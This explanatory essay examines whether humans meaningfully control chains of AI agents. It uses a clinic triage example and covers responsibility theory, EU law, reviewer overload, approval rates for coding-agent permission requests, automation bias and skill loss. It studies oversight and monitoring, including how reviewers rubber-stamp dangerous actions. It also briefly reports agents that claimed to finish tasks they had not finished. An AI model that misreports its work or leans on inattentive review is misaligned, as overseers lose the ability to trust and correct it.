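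*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that the phrase was central to United Nations talks on such weapons by 2014. A decade later it still had no generally accepted definition. The campaigners had asked for control over "individual attacks", but UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that others often left out those words, so the phrase could also mean control over a weapon system or some of its functions.

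Article 36 (2016) later warned that autonomy could broaden the idea of "an attack" until one human judgement covered many separate uses of force. A commander might then find a large operation acceptable overall even though parts of it broke the law. The clinic has a similar problem. The receptionist made one decision about a whole list, which looked acceptable because it was right for nearly every patient, but that doesn't mean she controlled what happened to the one patient for whom it was wrong.

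### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned the slogan into a theory. They started from an account of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. For a system of people and machines, they propose two necessary conditions:

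- Tracking: the system must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate a person from the effects.
- Tracing: at least one person who helps design or use the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold those effects against them because of their role.

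Tracking depends on what the system would do if the circumstances were different, so a good result doesn't prove it. In one of their examples, a program learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. The clinic's agents similarly used same-day requests as a sign of medical urgency. In a week when the two coincided, they would have sorted every appointment correctly without tracking urgency.

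Tracking doesn't guarantee good aims either. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and deserves blame because of that control.

Tracing can fail even when the people in a system together have all the necessary knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but expect the military to answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This kind of split is likely in chains that cross company boundaries. The booking company's engineers know how their software defines "urgent", while the manager knows that she will have to answer to the patient.

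### Near and distant reasons

A system can respond to some of a person's reasons and miss others. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges reasons by how closely they bear on what a system does. Proximal reasons are immediate and simple, such as a driver's intention to steer right. Distal reasons are more general, such as the plan to get home safely or the norms behind traffic law.

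They apply this to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The car responded well to near reasons, since it would have slowed down if the driver had braked. But the driver also wanted to arrive safely, and Tesla had not designed the car to serve that aim once he stopped paying attention. The car could, for example, have slowed down and pulled over after he ignored its warnings.

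In the clinic, the near reason was the manager's instruction to move the non-urgent appointments. Her distant reason was to make sure everyone who needed a doctor that week saw one. Each agent followed its immediate instruction, but her purpose still failed.

Some failures are visible only across many actions. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full calendar. But over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would never have chosen this pattern and could not have seen it by checking refusals one at a time.

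### Four links that pass and a chain that fails

The table applies both conditions to each handover in the clinic. It treats the latest instruction as the reason the agent should track.

| Handover | What the agent had to respond to | Did it respond? | Who understands this step and can answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager to assistant | The instruction to move all but the urgent appointments | Yes, it asked for the non-urgent ones to be moved | The manager |
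| Assistant to scheduling agent | The request to move non-urgent appointments | Yes, using its software's definition of "urgent" | The booking company's engineers |
| Scheduling agent to triage agent | The request to sort appointments by that definition | Yes, it applied the definition correctly | The triage company's engineers |
| Scheduling agent to receptionist | Her decision to approve or refuse | Yes, it waited for her click | The receptionist, but only for the click |

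Each handover meets both conditions, but the chain as a whole fails both. If the patient had been sicker, the manager would have had a stronger reason to keep the appointment, but the triage agent would have produced the same list. No one both knew how the three agents together would interpret "urgent" and expected to answer to the patient.

The handovers pass because the table compares each step only with the previous message, so an auditor who certified the four steps separately would miss the failure. The original tracking condition is stricter. It requires a response to human reasons through every layer of software, and a message between two agents isn't a human reason.

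### Three people with partial control

Suppose the receptionist had to approve every message between the agents as well as the final list. She could stop the job at any point, but her control would be nominal because she would still have no medical knowledge to base a refusal on. Article 36 similarly said that pressing a "fire" button on a computer's prompting, without awareness, is not control in any substantive sense. Jenkins and colleagues say an overseer needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating a problem. More approval requests would give the receptionist more chances to intervene but no more of the facts. Someone else could still have meaningful control, because tracing requires only one suitable person. Experiments can test whether reviewers who have the facts use them.

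A doctor might set the limits in advance and see none of the steps. She writes down which patients must keep their appointments, tests the agents on records from last year's closure, and goes on holiday. Her control can still be meaningful on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, which doesn't require a controller to be close to the effects in time or space. They say people can also gain control by simplifying the machine's surroundings, for example by building separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. The doctor could similarly exclude every patient with a serious condition from the agents' job. But she must also understand how the agents will behave within her limits. A commander sending out an autonomous weapon would likewise have to judge its accuracy, the likely presence of civilians, the risk of tampering and whether staff could switch it off in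 time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that official procedures alone ensure commanders can do this.

Finally, suppose the manager understands the chain thoroughly and can stop it at any moment, but reads its log only on Fridays. She meets the tracing condition, but being able to stop the chain helps only if she can notice a problem, decide what to do and act before the harm becomes irreversible. If the urgent patient's appointment was on Tuesday, she will be three days late. A daily review before the closure could restore her control, so how often she checks the log matters as much as what she can stop. Some chains form within seconds, too fast for any review schedule, and she would have to set limits on those beforehand.

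### Control exercised in advance

Baum and colleagues argue that setting limits in advance should become a central part of overseeing agents. If people approve every action, they lose the benefit of having an agent, but if they review only the overall results, they may find the harm too late. The principal should therefore write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It has four kinds of content, which in the clinic might be:

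- Purpose: clear the week without delaying anyone who needs a doctor.
- Limits: move appointments by no more than four weeks, and cancel none.
- Considerations: symptoms in the notes matter more than how the patient booked.
- Triggers for asking a person: send any record without a clear follow-up date to a nurse.

After each run, the principal compares the agent's actions with the agenda and revises the agenda. The research leader might discover that she had never written down her commitment to her students. People still intervene during the work, but the agenda determines when. This requires technology that can represent reasons with exceptions, keep records that a person can realistically read, and apply revisions quickly.

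Under this proposal, the principal must answer for harm within her role even if she did everything right. She owes the people affected an explanation, but she doesn't necessarily deserve blame.

Article 36 would object that setting limits in advance isn't enough, at least when a machine may kill someone. But an agenda for very dangerous work could require a person to decide before each irreversible action, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Requiring this for every action would bring back the constant approvals that the agenda was meant to avoid.

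Baum and colleagues also consider the objection that an agenda and a schedule of inspections can become "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator without changing what the agent does. They reply that their requirements make this easier to identify, though that helps only if someone outside the organisation looks. Another objection is that a careful principal may, through bad luck, fail to think of the case that goes wrong. They accept this, but reply that she still owes an answer, even though luck can affect whether she has a good excuse. They also admit that the method takes time and attention, which a busy clinic manager may not have.

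Improving the agenda after the first run does not help the patient harmed in that run. Baum and colleagues suggest testing draft agendas in simulations, which might have exposed the problem with "urgent" if the test records included a patient like this one. They also doubt that current agents meet their technical requirements. In one study they cite, agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should wait before using high-risk agents if those agents need this kind of oversight and cannot yet support it.

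The proposal's biggest limitation for delegation chains is that it covers only a single principal and leaves out agents that negotiate with one another. The manager's agenda, like any other message, could lose content at each handover. A sensible first step would be to attach the original every time and have someone check the final list against it. This would not resolve cases where another company's agent has its own agenda.

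### Is the concept too vague?

Critics have complained since the weapons debate that "meaningful" is undefined. Article 36 replied in 2016 that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague, and that "meaningful" was meant to start a negotiation about what kind of control people need. That is a fair reply from a campaigner, but engineers need a more precise definition.

Tracking and tracing are more definite, but they don't settle what it means to "understand" a system. According to Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, it could mean knowing how the system usually behaves, or it could require expert knowledge of its inner workings. Kozlovski explains that the theory is deliberately open on this point so that people can adapt it to different uses. Mateescu offers a workable middle standard for delegation. Users don't need to know the technical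 design, but they must be able to work out what the agents did, on whose authority and for what purpose. By that standard, oversight fails once a chain becomes too complex for its users to follow.

### Can a company meet the tracing condition on paper?

Kozlovski argues that a company can't meet the tracing condition just by naming a responsible person. That person also needs suitable training and a practical way to act on the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise want people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as someone to blame afterwards.

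Their formal definition is weaker than that, however, because it requires a person only to be "in the position to understand" the system. The careless manager, who ignored the warning about the word "urgent", was in a position to understand the problem but did nothing to prevent the harm. In her case, the condition is better at identifying who should answer for the harm than at showing that anyone was in control.

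A stricter test would be to give the named person ten difficult patient records before the job starts and ask them to predict what the chain will do with each. If they cannot predict the results reasonably well, or have no power to change them, they do not control the chain.

### Whose reasons count?

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons but does not specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for the reasons of users, designers, lawmakers and others, and accept that people will disagree about which reasons are relevant. In the clinic, the manager wants to clear the week, the doctor on duty wants a manageable number of patients, and each patient wants to be seen.

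*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp 2022) tries to make the condition more precise by requiring systems to track good reasons rather than whatever motivates someone. This would rule out an owner's wish to earn a bonus by turning patients away. Kozlovski objects that people are entitled to make bad choices. It isn't obvious, for example, that a self-driving car should refuse a gambler's request to go to a casino. Veluwenkamp also raises the difficulty that some good reasons apply to everyone, so a system that tracks them may not be under any particular person's control. Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come with a role. The duty to protect urgent patients belongs to the manager because she runs the clinic.

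Roles don't settle every conflict, because one person can have several roles and different principals have different ones. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a rule that a vehicle should follow a near reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one. A car would then ignore a driver's wish to keep her speed if she was about to hit something. The rule would also have stopped the clinic's agents from moving an appointment just to clear the week, provided they recognised that the patient's case was urgent.

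The rule is less useful when two distant reasons conflict. Suppose the doctor has one free appointment and two patients. One is in more pain, and the other has already had two appointments postponed. Kozlovski argues that in many such cases the reasons don't make one choice better than the other, and that giving each reason a numerical weight creates false precision. An agent could pass these cases to a person, but if there are many of them, the agent would save little work. At a minimum, the agent should show that there was a choice to make, so that the clinic can decide how to handle such cases and defend its decision to the patient who has to wait.

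### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The degree of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and guard against relying on it too much. They must also be able to override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

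If these duties applied to the triage agent, the receptionist would be a poor choice of overseer because she cannot judge its output. The AI Act therefore requires much more than a stop button. Baum and colleagues argue that control in advance can help meet Article 14, though how much oversight is enough depends on the case. But the duties apply to each high-risk system separately, so the triage agent might have a qualified overseer while nobody watches how the scheduling agent uses its results.

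Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for some contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent, with stricter conditions for health data. Organisations relying on the contract or consent exception must let people ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

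In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a lender refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would lose protection, because the agency could deny having decided anything and the lender could not explain how the agency calculated the score.

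By the same reasoning, the triage agent's sorting could count as the decision in the clinic, because the scheduling agent and the receptionist both relied on it completely. That would put duties on the company that knows how the sorting works. A court would first have to accept that postponing a medical appointment can affect someone as significantly as refusing a loan, which seems plausible for a patient who urgently needs a doctor.

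Article 14 is mainly about what an overseer is able to do, while *SCHUFA* depended on how much people actually relied on the machine. A high approval rate alone wouldn't prove heavy reliance, because a doctor who reads every record may still agree with a good list almost every time. But in the careful version, the doctor checked only 40 of the 400 appointments, so the agents' sorting was in practice the decision for the other 360 patients.

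## Do human reviewers control what they approve?

Human reviewers often don't control what they approve. Users of Claude Code approved 97% of its permission requests, and in an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers approved 86% of dangerous requests. People seem to review better when they know the subject and haven't already seen dozens of requests, so it matters a lot which decisions they are asked to review. Many agents depend on human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work.

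### When decisions arrive faster than people can judge them

In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar give a simple model of how approval can lose its meaning. They compare the number of decisions that need approval each day with the number a reviewer can properly understand. If the first number is no larger than the second, she can look into every decision. If it is much larger, she keeps approving decisions without understanding them.

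Suppose a reviewer works 480 minutes a day and needs 12 minutes per decision, so H is 40. If agents send her 400 decisions a day, she can spend 72 seconds on each, or study 40 properly and approve the other 360 without studying them. Either way, she has signed off on 400 decisions and cannot have understood them all.

The argument depends on five assumptions:

- Agents can produce decisions faster than any fixed group of people can check them.
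- Every decision needs a formal human approval.
- Authority attaches to single decisions.
- Nobody owns a whole batch.
- The organisation cares more about speed than about careful review.

It also covers only decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong. Romanchuk and Bondar place the breaking point where G exceeds τH, with τ depending on the decisions, the reviewer and the tools. They have no data to support this model, since they don't measure τ and their examples are schematic.

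They also claim that review collapses at the breaking point instead of declining gradually, which doesn't follow from the assumptions. In 72 seconds, a reviewer could still notice that an appointment had moved to a Sunday, though probably not that a patient's symptoms were getting worse. Review seems more likely to fail first for the faults that take longest to see.

The model applies even to diligent, rested reviewers. Reid and colleagues describe a more psychological problem, "oversight saturation", in which repeated requests wear people down until they approve by reflex. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. The two explanations call for different remedies. Shorter shifts might help a tired reviewer, but not one who faces 400 decisions a day and has time for only 40.

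### Can more automated checks make people look less?

After a failure, companies often add another automated check. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this can backfire. Each new check gives the reviewer a signal she can read in a second, such as a green tick for a passed test, but the work itself still takes just as long to study. If she is short of time, she will rely on the ticks. Eventually her colleagues do the same, and reviewers rarely open the work itself.

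A field study allows a partial test. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of code changes per engineer with the help of AI. Review at the company changed a great deal:

| Share of code changes with | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
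| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

The number of changes roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only 50%. The number of changes that went without human review rose about ninefold.

These results fit the capacity argument well. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. Reviewers apparently had a fixed capacity for careful review and approved most of the extra changes with just a click.

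The evidence that checks themselves make people look less is weaker. If the AI reviews had that effect, each person would have written fewer comments, but they didn't. Changes written by AI also drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer. But the workload and the number of AI reviews rose together, so the study can't separate their effects. A better test would show some reviewers more ticks than others while giving everyone the same workload.

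The laboratory study *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) supports part of the argument, that people can be reassured by the wrong evidence. Its 36 participants supervised AI agents, running tests and inspecting the results, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others.

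### How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers have a formula for this. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it as

agents per person = (time an agent can be left alone + attention it needs) / attention it needs.

A person can leave an agent alone until its performance falls below an acceptable level. If an agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, it takes up a fifth of the person's time, so one person can supervise (12 + 3)/3 = 5 agents.

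*FleetScape* (2026) applies a version of the formula to drones and arrives at about 10.6 per pilot. Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* with people directing simulated robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight.

The trouble is that failures can cluster. A supervisor with five agents is busy every minute even if they take turns perfectly. If all five need help at once, the last one waits 12 minutes. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time to the formula:

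agents per person = time alone / (attention + waiting) + 1.

If the agents wait three minutes on average, the answer drops from five to 12/(3 + 3) + 1 = 3.

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, where each operator supervised four drones, including waiting time in the model cut predicted capacity by up to 67%. The main cause was operators failing to notice that a drone needed help. Predicted capacity fell by 36% even in a highly automated system where operators only had to handle exceptions. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, a fourth agent would keep the supervisor busy 80% of the time, so the limit by this standard would also be three.

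AI agents are especially likely to fail together, since many share a model and one website outage can stop all of them. An operator's average workload does not show this risk. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots would occupy one operator for between 8.5% and 31% of the time, but notes that these averages don't limit how many alarms can go off at once.

The formula also assumes that someone can see when an agent is in trouble. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that moves quickly towards its target and into a dead end, but is doing well if measured by its speed. The clinic's triage agent also sorted quickly and never asked for help, so by the formula the receptionist could have supervised hundreds like it.

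### What users of coding agents approve

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Users approved 97% of requests, but this proves little by itself, since most requests were for harmless, routine commands. In a more informative experiment, Anthropic replaced one permission request in the middle of a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, so the right answer was known. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

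The length of the session mattered, but most testers missed the danger even when they had seen few requests. Cutting the number of requests may therefore not be enough.

One reason for caution about these figures is that Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the results to justify a new default, in which an automated check replaces most of the requests. Another is that the testers had none of their own code at stake, and developers protecting real projects might look harder. Some real-world data point the same way as the figures. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

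In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. The data are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, but the finding matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

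Users question larger decisions more often than smaller ones, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its permission requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user can judge, whereas a permission request may be one line of code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that showing people a permission prompt doesn't ensure that they understand it.

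Supervision also changes with experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. People with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. In 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 32% the user supplied missing technical information or a correction. On Anthropic's developer platform, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Zhu and Cai warn that having a takeover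 button does not prove that people have effective control.

Users who often correct an agent can still miss security flaws in its code. *SWE-chat* (2026) studied real coding sessions and found that users interrupted or corrected the agent after about half of their prompts. They corrected it about as often when it wrote all the code as when they shared the work. Yet code written entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 for code written by people alone.

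### Automation bias

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the system didn't flag. The clinic's receptionist could make both at once by following a wrong list and missing the patient who was left off it.

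Medical training doesn't fully protect clinicians from being misled by AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the AI's advice did not remove the effect.

The bias varies in strength. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. The bias was much weaker or absent among experts doing tasks similar to their usual work. Anthropic's paid testers may have had more in common with the online workers, so the 13.6% figure could be too pessimistic for developers who care about the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength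 of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable.

### Output doubled and reverts did not rise

A study by He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality as human review decreased at a software company. If review had been protecting the code, quality should have fallen. The share of reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 code changes, and output per developer roughly doubled by April 2026.

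This is evidence against the most alarming predictions. People usually notice within days when a change breaks a product, so a flood of such changes would have shown up. The result may even mean that much of the earlier human review was not preventing the faults that lead to reverts.

But the number of reverts can grow even when their share of all changes stays steady. The study estimates that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all changes rose to 1.8 times. If a developer used to make 100 changes, including two reverts, she would now make 180, including about three reverts. The share of reverts would fall from 2% to 1.6%, but customers would encounter more faults.

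A revert also requires someone to notice a fault and choose to undo the change. A security hole can stay hidden for years, and a team may fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. With fewer people reading the code, some faults may take longer to find. He and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out such problems and describe the company as an unusually favourable case.

Above all, reverts measure how the work turned out, not whether the reviewers controlled it. If the agents and automated reviewers are good enough, someone who approves everything without reading it will have an excellent record until those systems make a mistake. Software companies can then often restore the previous version, but the clinic cannot undo a delay.

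### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The six remedies below differ a lot in how well anyone has tested them.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewers | A large experiment by a company that sells one | They may share the agents' blind spots |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Experiments with people | Each decision takes longer |
| Sending people fewer, riskier decisions | Test results and usage data | Something has to recognise the risky cases |
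| Required reasons | An experiment on accountability | People can have an AI write the reasons |
| Random deep checks | Calculation | They rarely find a single rare mistake |
| One owner for a whole batch | Argument only | The owner may not find the errors |

Anthropic's automated check stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Not every AI supervisor is as useful. *ReplayRCA* (2026) compared five that watched other agents work, and one of them intervened in 8 of 25 runs that were going well. The two best supervisors did the most reasoning at each checkpoint.

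This kind of check might not have helped the clinic's patient. Anthropic's version looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and moving an appointment was part of the scheduling agent's job. The clinic would need a reviewer that compared the list with the manager's original words and the medical records, preferably built on a different model from the triage agent's.

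*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to make their own decision before they see it. Deciding first takes longer, however. If it raises the time per decision from 12 minutes to 15, a reviewer can make 32 decisions a day instead of 40. Explanations are less dependable, because they can make people trust the AI too much and help mainly when checking an answer is much easier than working it out. An extra "Are you sure?" box is a poor substitute for deciding first, because more clicking is likely to add to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

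Sending people fewer cases works only if the system picks the right ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test of two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. To make the results 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases but only 29.6% of the other's. In a job with 400 appointments, they would review 157 records with the first system and 118 with the second. But the clinic's triage agent would have had no reason to flag the patient it misjudged, so a rule that doesn't depend on the agent has to select some of the cases for human review.

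*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes combining random checks with required reasons. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work at an AI company and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from an AI. If nobody could, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depended on it until someone understood it. The paper cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. A written reason is a weaker check than a spoken explanation because the reviewer can ask a chatbot to write it.

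They calculate that if people fail to understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one example. If the share is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. In the clinic, if the agents had misplaced all 12 urgent patients, a doctor's random check of 40 records would have had a 72% chance of including at least one of them. With only one misplaced patient, as in the careful version, the chance is one in ten. Random checks are therefore likely to catch widespread errors but miss an isolated one.

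Romanchuk and Bondar suggest giving a whole batch a single owner. As alternatives, they mention slowing the agents to human speed, or letting the system decide openly and holding the organisation answerable. Unlike someone approving single items, a batch owner can stop the entire job or order more checks, but the owner still needs the time and knowledge that the receptionist lacks.

### A better job for the receptionist

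The clinic should stop asking the receptionist to approve the medical sorting. Her approval adds almost no protection, and it makes her the person others are likely to blame. She is better than any of the agents at answering other questions, such as which patients cannot come on the new date and who sounded worse on the phone this week.

A doctor should be responsible for the batch and have the power to stop it. Suppose 60 of the 400 patients have a serious condition, a recent abnormal test result or a follow-up due within two weeks. A fixed rule can pick them out of the records without the triage agent. Before seeing the agent's answers, the doctor decides whether each of the 60 can wait. This takes three hours at three minutes per record. She then spends an hour on 20 records chosen at random from the other 340. If she finds an urgent patient among those 20, she stops the job.

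This plan takes four hours instead of the 20 needed to read every record, and it would have caught the clinic's patient. A warning that appears only in the notes could still be missed, because the random check has only a 6% chance of including any one record. An AI reviewer could read all 340 sets of notes and pass the doubtful ones to the doctor, though checking those might take her more than four hours. She must also be able to judge them without the agent's help, and Reid and colleagues warn that people who oversee such systems may gradually lose that skill.

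## Do people lose the skills that agents exercise for them?

People probably do lose these skills to some extent, but the evidence is stronger for beginners than for experts. In several randomised experiments, people who had an AI's help with a task did worse soon afterwards when they worked without it. It is less clear whether experienced professionals lose skills they already have, since a well-known study of Polish doctors points to a loss and a later Norwegian one found none. The answer matters for the clinic's safeguards, because a doctor's review of the 60 riskiest records is useful only if she can still tell who needs to be seen that week, after years in which agents did most of the sorting.

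### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers think of human operators as unreliable, so they automate as much as they can.
2. The operator keeps whatever the designers could not automate. Mostly this means watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.
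3. Taking over requires practised control and a good knowledge of how the process behaves. People keep these abilities by using them, and they build up the knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens.
4. The machine now does the routine work that used to provide this practice.
5. The operator therefore gets worse at the job, while the cases that still need a person are unusual ones that demand more skill than average.

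Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She also thought that watching the machine was no easier than taking over. Companies install a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, so the person cannot check each decision and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Some operators seem to have resisted automation, since at one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to keep operators from switching the process to manual.

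The argument depends on routine work being good practice for emergencies. That isn't always true, since a pilot learns little about recovering from a stall from hours of steady flying by hand. It seems more plausible in the clinic, where a nurse probably learns to recognize a worrying record by reading hundreds of ordinary ones.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to show that an organisation can end up in this position without being careless. In the model, an organisation uses human checkers alongside an automated one and decides how much practice to pay for. The better the automated checker, the less extra human skill adds while that checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice. In one illustration, an organisation with a mediocre automated checker detects 86.8% of errors on normal days and 75.0% when the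 checker first fails. With an excellent one, it detects 99.3% on normal days but only 21.5% when the checker first fails, because its staff no longer practise.

These percentages come from numbers that Gan and Gan chose, not from measurements. The organisation with the excellent checker can still be better off overall if failures are rare. Retraining closes most of the gap within ten periods of the model, but a clinic that has to sort patients on the day the agents fail cannot wait that long.

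### Losing a skill, never learning it or exchanging it

People use "de-skilling" for several changes that need different evidence.

| Change | In the clinic | What a study has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | A doctor who sorted patients well gets worse at it | The same doctor's unaided work before and after |
| Never acquiring it | A new nurse who has always had the triage agent never learns to sort | New nurses who train with the agent and without it |
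| Exchanging it | A doctor gets worse at sorting but better at instructing and checking agents | Both the old skill and the new one |

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls the second change "never-skilling". It may be harder to notice because there is no earlier performance to compare with. The third change can be harmless. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation". A doctor whose AI marks suspicious spots on a screen may scan each image less closely and put more effort into viewing the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong.

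A person can also do badly with their skills intact, because they haven't followed what the machine was doing, trust it too much, or have stopped trying. A poor result on a single test, taken the day they lose access to the AI, may reflect any of these rather than lost skill.

Doing a task and judging someone else's work on it are also different skills. A restaurant critic can judge a meal without being able to cook it, but the critic has the whole meal to examine. The clinic's doctor has to notice a patient who is missing from the urgent list, which means redoing part of the sorting. Practice at doing a task probably helps people judge it more in some cases than in others, and few studies measure the two skills separately.

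### Airline pilots

In a 2014 simulator study by Casner and colleagues, which Gan and Gan summarise, pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills needed to fly manually, such as keeping track of the plane's position. Earlier research on other skills had also found that, without practice, people lose cognitive skills and skills that depend on accuracy faster than physical ones.

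Bainbridge also expected physical skills to fade, and some evidence supports this. When Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual precision approach in 2016, recent flying practice predicted performance better than total experience or the time since flight school. A long career may therefore do little to preserve the skills of someone who has stopped practising. In 2013 the American aviation regulator also reported an increase in manual handling errors.

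The comparison between pilots is observational, so those who are good at flying by hand may do it more often. It also doesn't show how fast a skill fades after a pilot hands over the task. If the pattern holds for other work, sorting patients should be among the skills more easily lost, since it is almost entirely mental work.

### Doctors looking for growths in the bowel

The most discussed evidence on experts comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*). Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on.

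Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier patients and 22.4% of the later ones. The confidence interval for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

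The later patients, however, were slightly younger than the earlier ones, which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust for how long the doctors spent looking, because they had no data on it. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382.

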